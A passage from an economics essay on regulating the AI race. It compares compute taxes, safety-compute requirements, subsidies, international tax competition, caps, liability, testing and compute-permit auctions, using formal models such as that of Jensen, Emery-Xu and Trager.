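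Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Safety requirements that don't limit speed also have limited effects. If every racing lab had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race.

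### When expensive compute makes AI less safe

Gan's model holds safety effort fixed in the race, so a tax that slows capability research does not reduce safety research. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), competing labs choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A higher price of compute leads them to buy less for both.

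If $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of compute for performance and safety, a lab's performance $p$ and its odds $s$ of avoiding a disaster are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

$A$ and $B$ measure how productive the two kinds of research are. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. For identical labs, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if

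$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half and a lab halves both uses of compute. If $\theta$ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, because the lost safety research matters more. A compute tax could therefore increase the danger. Exempting safety research would keep it affordable, but the regulator would again have to tell it apart from capability research.

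Treating labs differently can also backfire. Exempting one lab from the tax works like a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the risk of disaster as small as desired, because the favored lab gets so far ahead that it no longer has to cut corners. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Even favoring a lab that is somewhat more concerned about safety often does harm, because its rivals cut corners to keep up.

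Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. In their model, labs care only about performance relative to their rivals and cannot leave the race. If a lab also valued stronger AI for its own sake, it would still have some incentive to hurry even with a large subsidy.

### Taxes set by separate governments

Labs in different countries would face different taxes, and each government has a reason to set its own too low. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2016) study this problem for the climate in *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Responses to Climate Catastrophes in the Global Economy*. Their model has a developed North and a developing South, and warming makes a fall in productivity more likely in both. If the regions cooperate, their carbon taxes should converge. If each acts alone, the taxes diverge, and the regions save slightly more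 to prepare for the fall in productivity.

A country that would bear a quarter of the world's loss from an AI catastrophe, and counted only that loss, would set its AI tax at about a quarter of the cooperative rate. It might set the tax even lower because, as Faivre and Cen warn, companies may move to places with lower taxes. A lab that moved would take its jobs and tax revenue with it, but the country would still face the danger. Extra saving would not help if the catastrophe were extinction.

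An international tax would avoid this problem, but governments would need to verify that others were collecting it. *Agreements Have a Clock* studies the verification of such agreements.

### Taxes compared with caps, testing and liability

A tax is most useful when the danger from an advance is small enough that some advances are worth the risk and others are not, because the lab can then use what it knows about the benefits to decide whether to proceed. If extinction means a loss of 286 years of world consumption, as before, and consumption is about 80 trillion dollars a year, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction calls for a tax of about 23 billion dollars. A large lab might pay that for a very valuable advance. A one-in-ten-thousand chance calls for 2.3 trillion dollars, which in practice is a ban. The regulator would have to tell these two risks apart to choose the right tax, and nobody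 can yet do that reliably.

Taxes also have practical advantages. Governments already know how to collect and audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. The revenue could pay for oversight, so even a tax much too low to set the right pace could be worthwhile. Faivre and Cen report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses the federal center for AI standards, asked for 73 million dollars for AI work in fiscal 2027. A month of the 27-billion-dollar charge above would cover that request about 370 times.

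The case for caps is that a mistake in the tax rate can change the pace a lot. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits on quantity work better than prices when firms' marginal costs are nearly constant, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in quantity. Labs' marginal costs are nearly constant in Gan's race, because a month's lead is worth the same share of a lab's stake whatever pace the labs share.

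If the regulator charged labs 2 percent of the stake for each month they sped up, instead of 2.7 percent, they would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.0225, nine times as much as under the common rule. If it charged more than 2.75 percent, labs would gain nothing by arriving sooner, even if there were no danger. Errors in the rate would matter less if the tax rose with the hazard, but only a regulator who could measure the hazard could set such a tax. A cap on research compute would control the pace more directly.

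Liability, by contrast, works best for harms that are easy to trace to a developer and small enough for the developer to pay for, especially if developers understand the risks better than regulators do. Fraud or faulty medical advice may fit these conditions, but a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone does not. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as leaning toward liability, and the European Union as relying more on testing and bans.

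Testing is most useful when it can reveal the danger at a small scale and the developer can still withdraw the system. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's November principles for legislation combine risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators with a speed limit. The principles would therefore address both a lab's carelessness and its haste.

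A regulator could also cap the total compute for capability research and auction permits to use it. The cap would set the pace even if the regulator misjudged how much labs would pay, and the auction would raise revenue as a tax does. But the auction would still charge the leader and its followers the same price per unit of compute, and the richest lab might buy most of the permits. Limiting how many permits each lab could hold would prevent that, but it would also keep the labs close together and so preserve the race for the prize.
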